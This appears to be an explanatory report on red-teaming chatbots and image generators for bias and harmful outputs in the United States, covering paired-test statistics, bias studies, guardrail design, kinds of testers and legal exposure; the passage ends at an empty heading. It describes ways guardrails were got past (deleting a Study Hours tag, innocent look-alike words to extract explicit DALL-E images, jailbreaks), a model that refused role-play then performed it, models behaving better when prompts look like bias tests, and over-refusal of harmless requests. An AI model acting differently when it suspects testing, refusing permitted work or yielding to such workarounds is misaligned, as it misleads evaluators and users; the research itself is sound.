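# Red-Teaming AI Systems for Bias and Harmful Outputs: Methods and Legal Status in the United States

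## What is red-teaming for bias and harmful outputs, and who does it?

Red-teaming an AI system means probing it to find inputs or conditions that make it produce harmful output or show bias. Harmful output is content considered damaging under a law, a company policy or a stated test criterion, such as harassment or dangerous advice. Bias is a systematic difference, unjustified under the test's criterion, in how the system treats people or viewpoints. AI companies red-team their own products, mostly before release. Researchers, journalists and volunteers outside the companies probe the same products after release. In the United States, this outside testing is subject to the companies' contract terms and to hacking and copyright statutes that predate chatbots by decades.

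In one such test, in the summer of 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media examined ChatGPT before and after OpenAI's August 18 launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. Testers sent prompts in the weeks before the launch and repeated them afterward from the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all, according to the group's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. On those 201, the share of answers naming a crisis hotline fell from 33 percent before the launch to 23 percent after it, while the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. In a separate experiment, testers played four invented teenagers, each with a backstory and a crisis, on more than a dozen new accounts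 linked to a parent's account. They talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Other protections held, including ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play both before and after the launch.

OpenAI disputed the method, saying that much of the alert testing happened before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its reading. Only the accounts linked for longer are evidence of whether the alerts work. The testers also acknowledged a weakness in the before-and-after comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so the new mode may not have caused the difference in results.

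The persona experiment is clearly red-teaming, because the testers were looking for the point at which an alert would fire and pressed harder as each conversation went on. The 390 fixed prompts are closer to a benchmark, a standard set of questions and a scoring rule that produce a number people can compare across products or dates. A benchmark counts only failures that somebody has already thought of. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that outside human testers are valuable largely in areas where no reliable benchmark exists yet, and describes how the faults they find can later become automated tests. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* warns that a company can raise its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm.

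A formal audit requires more than either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. This requires access to non-public information. A red-teamer can show that a product failed on a given day, but an auditor is supposed to be able to determine whether the company's account of its safeguards is true.

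Security testing is the practice most similar to red-teaming and the one most often confused with it. A security tester imitates an attacker who wants to break into a system, steal data or shut something down. The faults a red-teamer looks for can occur without any attack, as when a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a teenager who asks about skipping meals, or a hiring tool ranks applicants differently by race. The distinction matters legally because existing protections for outside researchers mostly cover security work.

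### How a deployed chatbot is put together

Outsiders who say they are testing "a model" are almost always testing a product built around one. The model is the component trained to produce text or images. The company adds software around it, and a message passes through several stages of this software before an answer comes back.

The user first signs in to an account, which carries a stated age, a subscription tier, settings and often a memory of earlier conversations. The message then enters the system through the consumer app or website, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send prompts automatically and in bulk. The company's software typically adds a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions about how the model should behave. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a common arrangement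 in which one filter screens the prompt, the model generates an answer, and a second filter screens the answer before it leaves the system.

Much of an AI product can lie outside the model. Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI switches these on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers, so the same prompt can meet different protections depending on the user's apparent age. The testers also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never moved into the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. The seven-day test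 therefore can't show whether the accounts would eventually have switched, but it does show that a child can spend a week on the adult product after stating their age.

Guardrails are the measures meant to stop unwanted output, and they come in three kinds.

External filters sit before and after the model. They have to be fast and cheap, because they run on every message, and so they can analyze a text only shallowly, while the model behind them may do much more reasoning about the same text. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* traces many jailbreak-style failures to this mismatch. (A jailbreak prompt is an input worded so that a model produces output its guardrails were meant to prevent.)

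System prompts are the easiest guardrail to change, since the company only has to edit some text, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them. Study Hours, a feature of ChatGPT for Teens, illustrates the weakness of control by text, although the text in this case was visible to the user. Parents can set hours during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor rather than simply give answers, and the feature puts a short tag in front of each message. When testers deleted the tag, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI says it intended this flexibility.

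Alignment training changes the model itself. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Another method, Constitutional AI, has the model criticize its own answers against a list of written principles. Both methods can train on only a small sample of the conversations users will eventually have. They also tend to make models refuse harmless requests, which *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) counts as a persistent failure of current methods. A tester who looks only for dangerous answers will miss these refusals, which are a form of bias if they affect some groups or viewpoints more than others.

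Developers layer these measures in the hope that one will stop what another lets through, an approach that Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* compares to slices of Swiss cheese. The layers make it hard for outsiders to diagnose what happened. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a closed product declines to answer, a researcher often cannot tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model itself abstained, or the interface cut off the reply. Outsiders have the same difficulty when safeguards fail. In one of Common Sense Media's role-play tests, ChatGPT said it would not act out a scene, then began acting it out in the next sentence. The testers could document this but could not find out which guardrail had failed.

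### Who does the testing

In-house teams have the most access. They can test a model before it has any guardrails, after some are in place, and when the product is complete, and they can ask colleagues how it was trained. The company decides what to tell the public, often in a system card, the document on capabilities and risks that accompanies a major release. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centered AI, criticizes developers for advertising safety based on internal red-teaming that neither the government nor independent researchers can check.

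Hired contractors are outside specialists whom the company pays and directs, such as doctors, political scientists or firms that sell red-teaming. The company chooses which version of the model they test, which topics they focus on and how they report. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs in choosing a version. Testing a model without guardrails shows the worst it can do, but that model does not behave like the product people will use. Testing the finished product solves that problem, but by then the public already has it. External testers with early access to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its defenses by using innocent words for things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses before deployment. The hiring company, however, receives the findings and decides how much of them to disclose.

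Invited assessors are separate organizations that examine a system by agreement with its developer and may publish under their own name. Some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Invited assessors can see non-public material, and a few are now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

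An independent tester probes a deployed system without being employed, hired or directed by its developer. Academics, reporters, nonprofit groups and curious individuals all qualify. They see what a paying customer sees, which is a narrower view than an in-house team has, but only this view includes everything real users encounter, including alerts and account bans. They can publish without the company's approval. However, they know little about how the product works, the company can alter it in the middle of a study, and their testing may break the company's rules. Longpre and colleagues argue that this work is still indispensable, partly because in-house teams may be too small and too uniform to represent a worldwide user base, and partly because a company that picks its own testers has a conflict of interest.

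Some testers do not fit neatly into one category. Common Sense Media's testing institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates. It sent OpenAI a draft for factual review and made corrections, but it gives companies no power to approve or edit its findings. It is an independent tester by the definition used here because the developer does not direct the work, though readers may want to consider its funding. Public red-teaming events are also a mixed case. At DEF CON, a large hacker conference, members of the public tested several companies' chatbots in August 2023 with the backing of the White House and technology companies. The volunteers did not work for any developer, but they had permission to test, which most independent testers lack.

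### Where the term comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency formed red teams to attack classified computer systems and report the weaknesses, and the practice then spread through the security industry.

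In AI, the meaning of red-teaming had widened by October 2023 to include any program that lets users find out which prompts produce bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023). That month, President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system and listed harmful or discriminatory outputs first among its examples. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* noted that this departs far from security usage, because the flaw need not concern security and the tester need not imitate an attacker. The order also said the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer, which describes an invited assessor much better than a reporter who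 tests a system through a subscription. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but the broad meaning survived. The Justice Department had already used it in 2024, when it included biased and discriminatory outputs in its description of what this kind of research looks for.

Some researchers object to the wider use. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming, a discipline for questioning plans before anyone commits to them, has been reduced to testing finished models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, so that testers also examine the parts of a system that are not AI. Both criticisms apply less to a test like Common Sense Media's, which covered parental controls and account settings as well as the chatbot's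 answers.

### The legal layers

An independent tester in the United States can face several kinds of trouble that are easy to confuse. Criminal liability means the government prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. Civil liability means someone, most likely the company, sues for money or for a court order to stop the testing. The company can also ban the tester's account without going to court, which ends any research that depended on that access.

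A tester who opens an account accepts the terms of service, which include the company's usage policy, and Longpre and colleagues note that the company can respond to a breach with a ban or legal action. Testers may also face civil or criminal liability under two federal statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the main anti-hacking law, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Other laws make it a crime to produce or possess certain material, above all child sexual abuse material. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test for or fix security flaws and with care to avoid harm. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias is not obviously security research. A company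 can also promise not to sue or ban people who follow its rules for research. Such a promise is one form of safe harbor, a rule or commitment that shields people who meet stated conditions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* concluded that good-faith AI research outside security still has no clear safe harbor in law.

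## How do testers find and measure bias?

A single answer from a chatbot rarely reveals bias. If a model rejects a job applicant named Jamal, the résumé may have been weak. Testers therefore rely on paired tests, in which they send the model two inputs that differ only in one trait, such as a name, and compare the outputs.

The tester chooses a decision with few possible answers, such as whether to invite an applicant to a phone interview, and writes two versions of the same application that differ in one trait. The text may state the trait outright, such as a religion or party membership, or imply it through a first name, pronoun or dialect. Everything else stays the same, including the job posting, the instructions and the model's settings. If one prompt contains both candidates, the tester randomizes their order because models can favor whoever comes first. The tester repeats the comparison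 with many applications and several names per group so that the result does not depend on one odd résumé or the associations of one name. Before comparing the groups, the tester also reruns some identical prompts to see how often the model changes its answer to the same prompt.

Civil rights groups and economists developed this method to detect discrimination by people. For decades, fair-housing organizations in the United States have sent matched pairs of testers, one Black and one White, to ask about the same apartment. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces today's résumé audits of AI to a 2004 field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.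 In a 2022 study, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and still found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

Models allow a stricter test than employers do. A recruiter who receives two identical résumés under different names will notice, so field experimenters have to vary the text a little. A model that handles each request separately has no memory of the other version, and the pair can be identical down to the last comma. (Paired tests of online job and housing platforms often need fake accounts, which carry legal risks of their own.)

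### Counting the pairs

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 résumé pairs, with one kind of name on version A and another on version B, and gets these decisions:

| | Model selects B | Model rejects B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model selects A** | 410 | 90 |
| **Model rejects A** | 50 | 450 |

The model selects version A in 410 + 90 = 500 cases (50 percent) and version B in 410 + 50 = 460 cases (46 percent). Could chance explain the four-point gap?

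The 860 pairs in which both versions had the same outcome don't show whether the system favors one name over the other. If the name made no difference, the other 140 pairs should split roughly evenly, about 70 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one. If b is the number of pairs in which only A succeeds and c is the number in which only B does, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), here (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) ≈ 11.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value of at least 11.4 less than once in a thousand. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it and would give 10.9.

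US employment law uses a cruder measure, the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended. In the example, the ratio is 46/50, or 0.92, which passes. Version B's rate would have to fall below 40 percent to fail.

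A gap can be statistically clear and still pass a legal rule of thumb, because the statistic tests whether the gap is real and the ratio measures how large it is. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the gap would still be four points, but McNemar's statistic would drop to about 1.1 and the tester could not tell whether the gap was real. The ratio also depends on how selective the decision is. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap was about 3.2 points, smaller than the one in the example, but its ratio of about 0.67 would have failed because few applicants of either race got a callback. Passing does not guarantee legality, since the guidelines allow smaller differences to count when they are significant both statistically and in practice. For example, an employer who ran 100,000 applicants of group B through this model would turn away about 4,000 of them because of their names.

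Some of the 140 split pairs would probably have split anyway, because models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite measurements on six models in clinical tasks, where 2.5 to 23.7 percent of identical reruns ended in a different action. These random changes increase both the 90 and the 50 but on average do not affect the difference between them, so McNemar's test still works. Many studies report a simpler figure, the share of answers that change when the trait changes (14 percent here), which means little unless the tester also reports how many answers change when the same prompt is rerun.

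Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks 36 combinations of groups, tasks and question formats at the usual 5 percent significance threshold should expect one or two false alarms even if the model is perfectly fair. Careful researchers therefore set a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows, and a result that meets the stricter threshold is said to "survive correction."

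### Hiring and medical decisions

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models for racial and gender bias, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency-room triage, added names that signal race and gender, and asked the models for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They made 36 comparisons across 40,726 requests, and none showed a difference that was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to +0.2. In the rankings, the order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as any demographic signal, and those listed first gained about a tenth of a position.

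A test may find no bias only because it isn't sensitive enough to detect it. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage data. Their analysis estimated the large ones almost exactly but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large disparities in these five models under these prompts, but it does not rule out small ones.

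Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 résumé pairs through each of 14 models, enough to detect small gaps, using about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, approved only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. That gap of 2.12 percentage points is close to what field experiments find in human employers. Each of the 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favored Black-named candidates, by as much as 3.01 points for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the 13 still favored Black names after correction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in alignment training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but the audit cannot establish it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only earlier model in the comparison.

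Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple prompts, added instructions not to discriminate, and found little bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a tester who read it without comparing the decisions would have missed the pattern.

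Models can lean the opposite way when asked about pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. But besides names and pronouns, the men's résumés carried words like "decisive" and the women's words like "empathetic," on the theory that real résumés and references differ in this way. When Keita and colleagues tested the wording separately on 300 résumés, the male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role that they tried, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. The overall gap is therefore larger than the effect of the name alone.

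In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain treatment, a field in which studies have repeatedly found that US doctors undertreat Black and Hispanic patients. They varied the patient's race and sex while keeping the case the same. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point scale in ratings of pain severity. They were much less precise for opioid prescriptions, and the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings affected the results far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and settings.

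### Dialect and other signals

Testers try names first, and developers know this. A model that treats the names Emily and Lakisha alike may still respond differently to Lakisha because of how she writes.

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise experiment from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and rate the speaker's character. They had language models judge the writer of each text, using texts in African American English and in Standard American English. The models attached more negative traits, such as "lazy," to the African American English texts. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the contrast between responses to stated race and to dialect was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These gave flattering descriptions of African Americans when a prompt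 mentioned race and negative ones when only the dialect implied it.

Newer models still show the pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026. When only the name signaled race, all 19 rated Black-named people slightly more hireable than White-named ones, by 3 percentage points on average. When the same statements were written in African American English, all 19 rated the writer less hireable, by 30 points on average. Testers who checked only for name bias in hiring would have concluded that these models favor Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that outsiders can most easily check and left the rest.

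The size of the dialect gap should be treated with some caution. Törnberg's hireability test used only 15 pairs of texts, and the researcher systematically inserted the dialect features, probably more densely than most people would use them in a job application. The models also rated the dialect texts 77 points lower for professional tone, which arguably only reflects a convention about workplace writing. That convention is a weaker explanation for the lower intelligence ratings that 16 of the 19 models gave the writers.

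How a tester poses the question also affects the gap. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three older models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, first separately and then side by side. Side-by-side rating widened most of the gaps, and in DeepSeek-V3 the standardized difference grew by about half. Employers make the same kind of side-by-side comparison when they ask a model to rank applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran found no widening for names, so the effect may depend on whether the cue is dialect or a name, or on the age of the models.

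The result of a bias test can depend on how testers signal a user's race. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signaled race through a name, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations or an outright statement. Patterns of answers were more similar between Black and White users signaled in the same way (a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 is identical) than between different signals for the same group (about 0.66). In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to be treated better than White users with some signals and worse with others. A finding of "no racial bias" therefore applies only to the signal tested, such as names or dialect, and testers should report it that way.

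### Images, where there is no pair

When a prompt contains no trait to vary, such as a request for a picture of "a person," testers generate many images from it and count how often each demographic group appears.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 photorealistic images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. Face-analysis software classified 94 percent of Gemini's people as women, 71 percent of GPT's as men, and over 96 percent of people across both models as white. GPT's results depended heavily on wording, with "a human being" producing men 99 percent of the time and "someone" producing women 73 percent of the time. A tester who tried only one of these phrases on GPT would have reported a strong bias toward men or women, depending on the phrase.

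Without a second version to compare against, the tester has to choose a baseline, such as women's share of the population or their share of the occupation in the prompt. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used US labor statistics as the baseline for 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. On average, the models showed women 20 to 46 percentage points less often than the workforce figures would predict. Women make up 48 percent of US scientists, but 82 to 99 percent of the generated scientists were men, so women were underrepresented by either baseline. For nursing, the result would depend on the baseline, because a generator that showed half its nurses as men would match the population but not the workforce. Both studies also rely on software to identify gender from generated faces, and its mistakes affect the counts.

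### Open-ended chat and political slant

Most people use chatbots for conversation, which doesn't produce yes-or-no answers that testers can compare. Older benchmarks avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions or measuring which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that these formats no longer resemble real chatbot use and make it hard to tell whether a model acts on a stereotype or only recognizes it.

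Testers have three main ways to score free text. They can require a short answer at the end, as Tonneau and colleagues did by asking for a single number or a yes or no, but this leaves the conversation itself unscored. They can count particular kinds of words. Keita and colleagues did this with recommendations their models wrote and found more words about warmth for women and more about initiative for men, though much of the difference came from adjectives already in the résumés. Testers can also have people or an automated judge, a model that evaluates another model's output, compare two whole answers, which captures more but adds the judge's errors.

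Tests of political slant mostly use judges. The paired prompts typically differ in viewpoint. One might ask the model to argue for a Republican health policy, and the other for a Democratic one. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, the judge reads answers on two matched topics, looks for asymmetries such as which facts each includes or leaves out, and gives a score from 0 to 2 and a direction, left or right.

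Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied a paired test with 1,350 pairs of prompts to six models. A pair of answers counted as even-handed if the model engaged with both sides in similar depth and with similar quality of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The judge was a Claude model, but it agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of cases, more often than human raters agreed with each other (85 percent). A better reason to doubt the comparison is that Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic noted that system prompts can noticeably change the scores. Llama 4's low score also depended partly on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when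 used as a judge, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An automated judge checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent better than earlier models. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotionally charged ones a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

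These companies are grading their own products, though Anthropic published its prompts and judging instructions so that others can rerun the test. Outside researchers have asked the public instead. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats an answer as neutral when liberals and conservatives approve of it to a similar degree. Its 7,434 participants rated 1,600 answers to 200 questions from Reddit users. By this measure, every model except Grok leaned liberal on average, although the lean varied by issue and most models leaned conservative on a few issues. A model can do well on Anthropic's test and still lean on this one, because writing equally thorough essays for both sides on request doesn't require the same skill as giving an answer that liberals and conservatives both accept when no side is requested.

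### Who decides what counts as bias

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. There is none for bias in general either, and people disagree about values as much as measurement. If a developer instructs its image generator to vary the race and sex of the people it draws, someone who measures bias against the makeup of the population would see a correction, while someone who thinks a model should simply reproduce the patterns in its data, or should never take account of race, would object to the instruction itself. Similarly, in the hiring results, some people might welcome a gap in favor of Black applicants as a counterweight to discrimination elsewhere, but Gao and colleagues reject this and hold that a screener favoring either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

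On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order aims to keep federal agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas," and it counts diversity, equity and inclusion among them, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). President Biden's 2023 order on AI had listed discriminatory outputs first among the flaws that red-teaming should find. Under the 2025 order, some measures developers took against such outputs may themselves count as bias.

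The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that agencies buy. Truth-seeking requires models to be truthful and accurate on factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires nonpartisan answers, and it forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) turned these principles into purchasing rules in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and new contracts for language models must require compliance. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In May, a Department of Energy letter (2026) applied the rules to that department's contracts.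 The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The memorandum prescribes no test for bias and no passing score. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as the usage policy and a model card, and for a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the system prompt, for the vendor's use of red-teaming against bias, and for the results of bias tests, for which OMB gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. The ban on encoding judgments also depends on the developer's intent, which a paired test cannot establish even when it shows that a model treats two viewpoints differently.

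The order and the memorandum govern only what the government buys, not what companies may sell to the public or what independent testers may measure. Researchers often avoid the dispute by choosing questions where almost everyone agrees that the trait is irrelevant. Tonneau and colleagues used only medical questions for which the right advice does not depend on race or sex. Such tests do not measure bias in the contested cases.

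### Do artificial prompts predict real use?

Whatever the criterion, critics can object that test prompts differ from what real users write. A tester might submit 24,000 job applications under different names, which no real applicant would do, and a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

There is good evidence for this objection. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used "he" less and "they" more when prompts resembled a familiar bias test than when prompts were less recognizable as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models an obvious comparison of identical applications under different names, and the models ranked the candidates equal every time. When asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The gaps Karvonen and Marks found appeared only when the prompts looked like real hiring.

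But disguising the test does not always change the result. Vohra and Ravikiran hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality, and models then mentioned a bias test unprompted only 2 percent of the time. The disguised rankings still showed no detectable racial gap. Neither rewording the instructions nor having the model submit its decision through a software command, as an automated hiring system might, revealed one. The perfect ties were also less suspicious than they looked, because the models tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. Some findings also hold across artificial setups. Tonneau and colleagues got almost identical results with three separate lists of names, and Young and Matthews found no racial difference in either of two independent sets of medical cases.

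Direct evidence from real conversations is scarce because only the companies have access to them. OpenAI ran its political judge on a sample of ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed any sign of political bias. This supports the view that charged test questions exaggerate the problem for a typical user. But the figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it is weak evidence of how often responses in political conversations are biased.

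Artificial tests are generally better at showing that a model can discriminate under stated conditions than at estimating how often it does so in practice. The gap between tests and practice is widest in hiring. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its applicant-screening tools discriminate by race, sex and age. The hiring studies described here sent prompts written by researchers to general-purpose models. None tested a screening product like Workday's, with its own instructions, filters and ranking rules, on the applicants it actually screens.

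## How do testers draw out harmful outputs?

A tester can recognize harmful output from a single answer, while finding bias usually requires comparing two. For example, a chatbot that tells a 13-year-old how to hide an eating disorder has failed regardless of what it tells anyone else. Finding the conversations that produce such answers is harder. Testers can't try every conversation, so they follow a cycle of steps that narrows the search and leaves a record other people can check.

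### The working cycle

Testers start by deciding which harms to look for. Common Sense Media lists five "Red Lines," failures that can do children extreme and often irreversible damage: facilitating suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation, access to dangerous substances or disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality. The right list depends on who uses the product. Before testing for cultural bias in nine Asian countries, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asked local experts which stereotypes mattered most, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). India's experts added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

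The tester then writes a criterion for failure, ideally before seeing any answers. In a pilot program described below, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), counted a violation when an application either released prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so a chatbot could not pass by refusing everything. Common Sense Media also sets a minimum passing score, which is currently 95 percent for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis.

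Testers also have to decide which kind of user to imitate. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) points out that language models can produce biased, toxic or dangerous content in response to innocent prompts as well as malicious ones. IMDA told its testers to write like ordinary users and showed them examples of prompts that were too adversarial, while NIST told its red-teamers to break the guardrails. Ordinary users could accidentally run into the failures IMDA found, but some of those NIST found may only happen to people who try to cause them.

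Testers usually begin with a plain request in a new conversation. If the product refuses, they change the wording, the persona or the length of the conversation, preferably one at a time so that they can tell which change mattered. They should record the whole conversation, the date, and the account's age and settings, because the company may later change the product. NIST also asked each red-teamer in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort this took, and whether it was obvious when a violation had occurred.

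Someone other than the person who wrote the prompts should grade the answers. In Singapore, testers at the in-person event flagged 2,209 answers as biased, but trained annotators accepted only 1,335 of them. Graders can also be unsure. NIST's annotators found a guardrail violation in 185 judgments, found none in 445, and could not tell in another 111. Testers use these decisions to calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted output under a stated counting rule. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) examines how testers should make these decisions.

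The tester then repeats any prompt that produced a bad answer, to check whether it was a fluke, and reports the results. Common Sense Media lets companies check its findings for factual errors before publication and notes any changes they have made in the meantime. Ordinary users have a less effective way to report harmful answers. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, submitted 20 harmful answers through OpenAI's reporting form, using an account registered to a teenager in Ireland. After two weeks it had received one reply, which did not identify the report it was answering, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

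### Techniques and what each is good at

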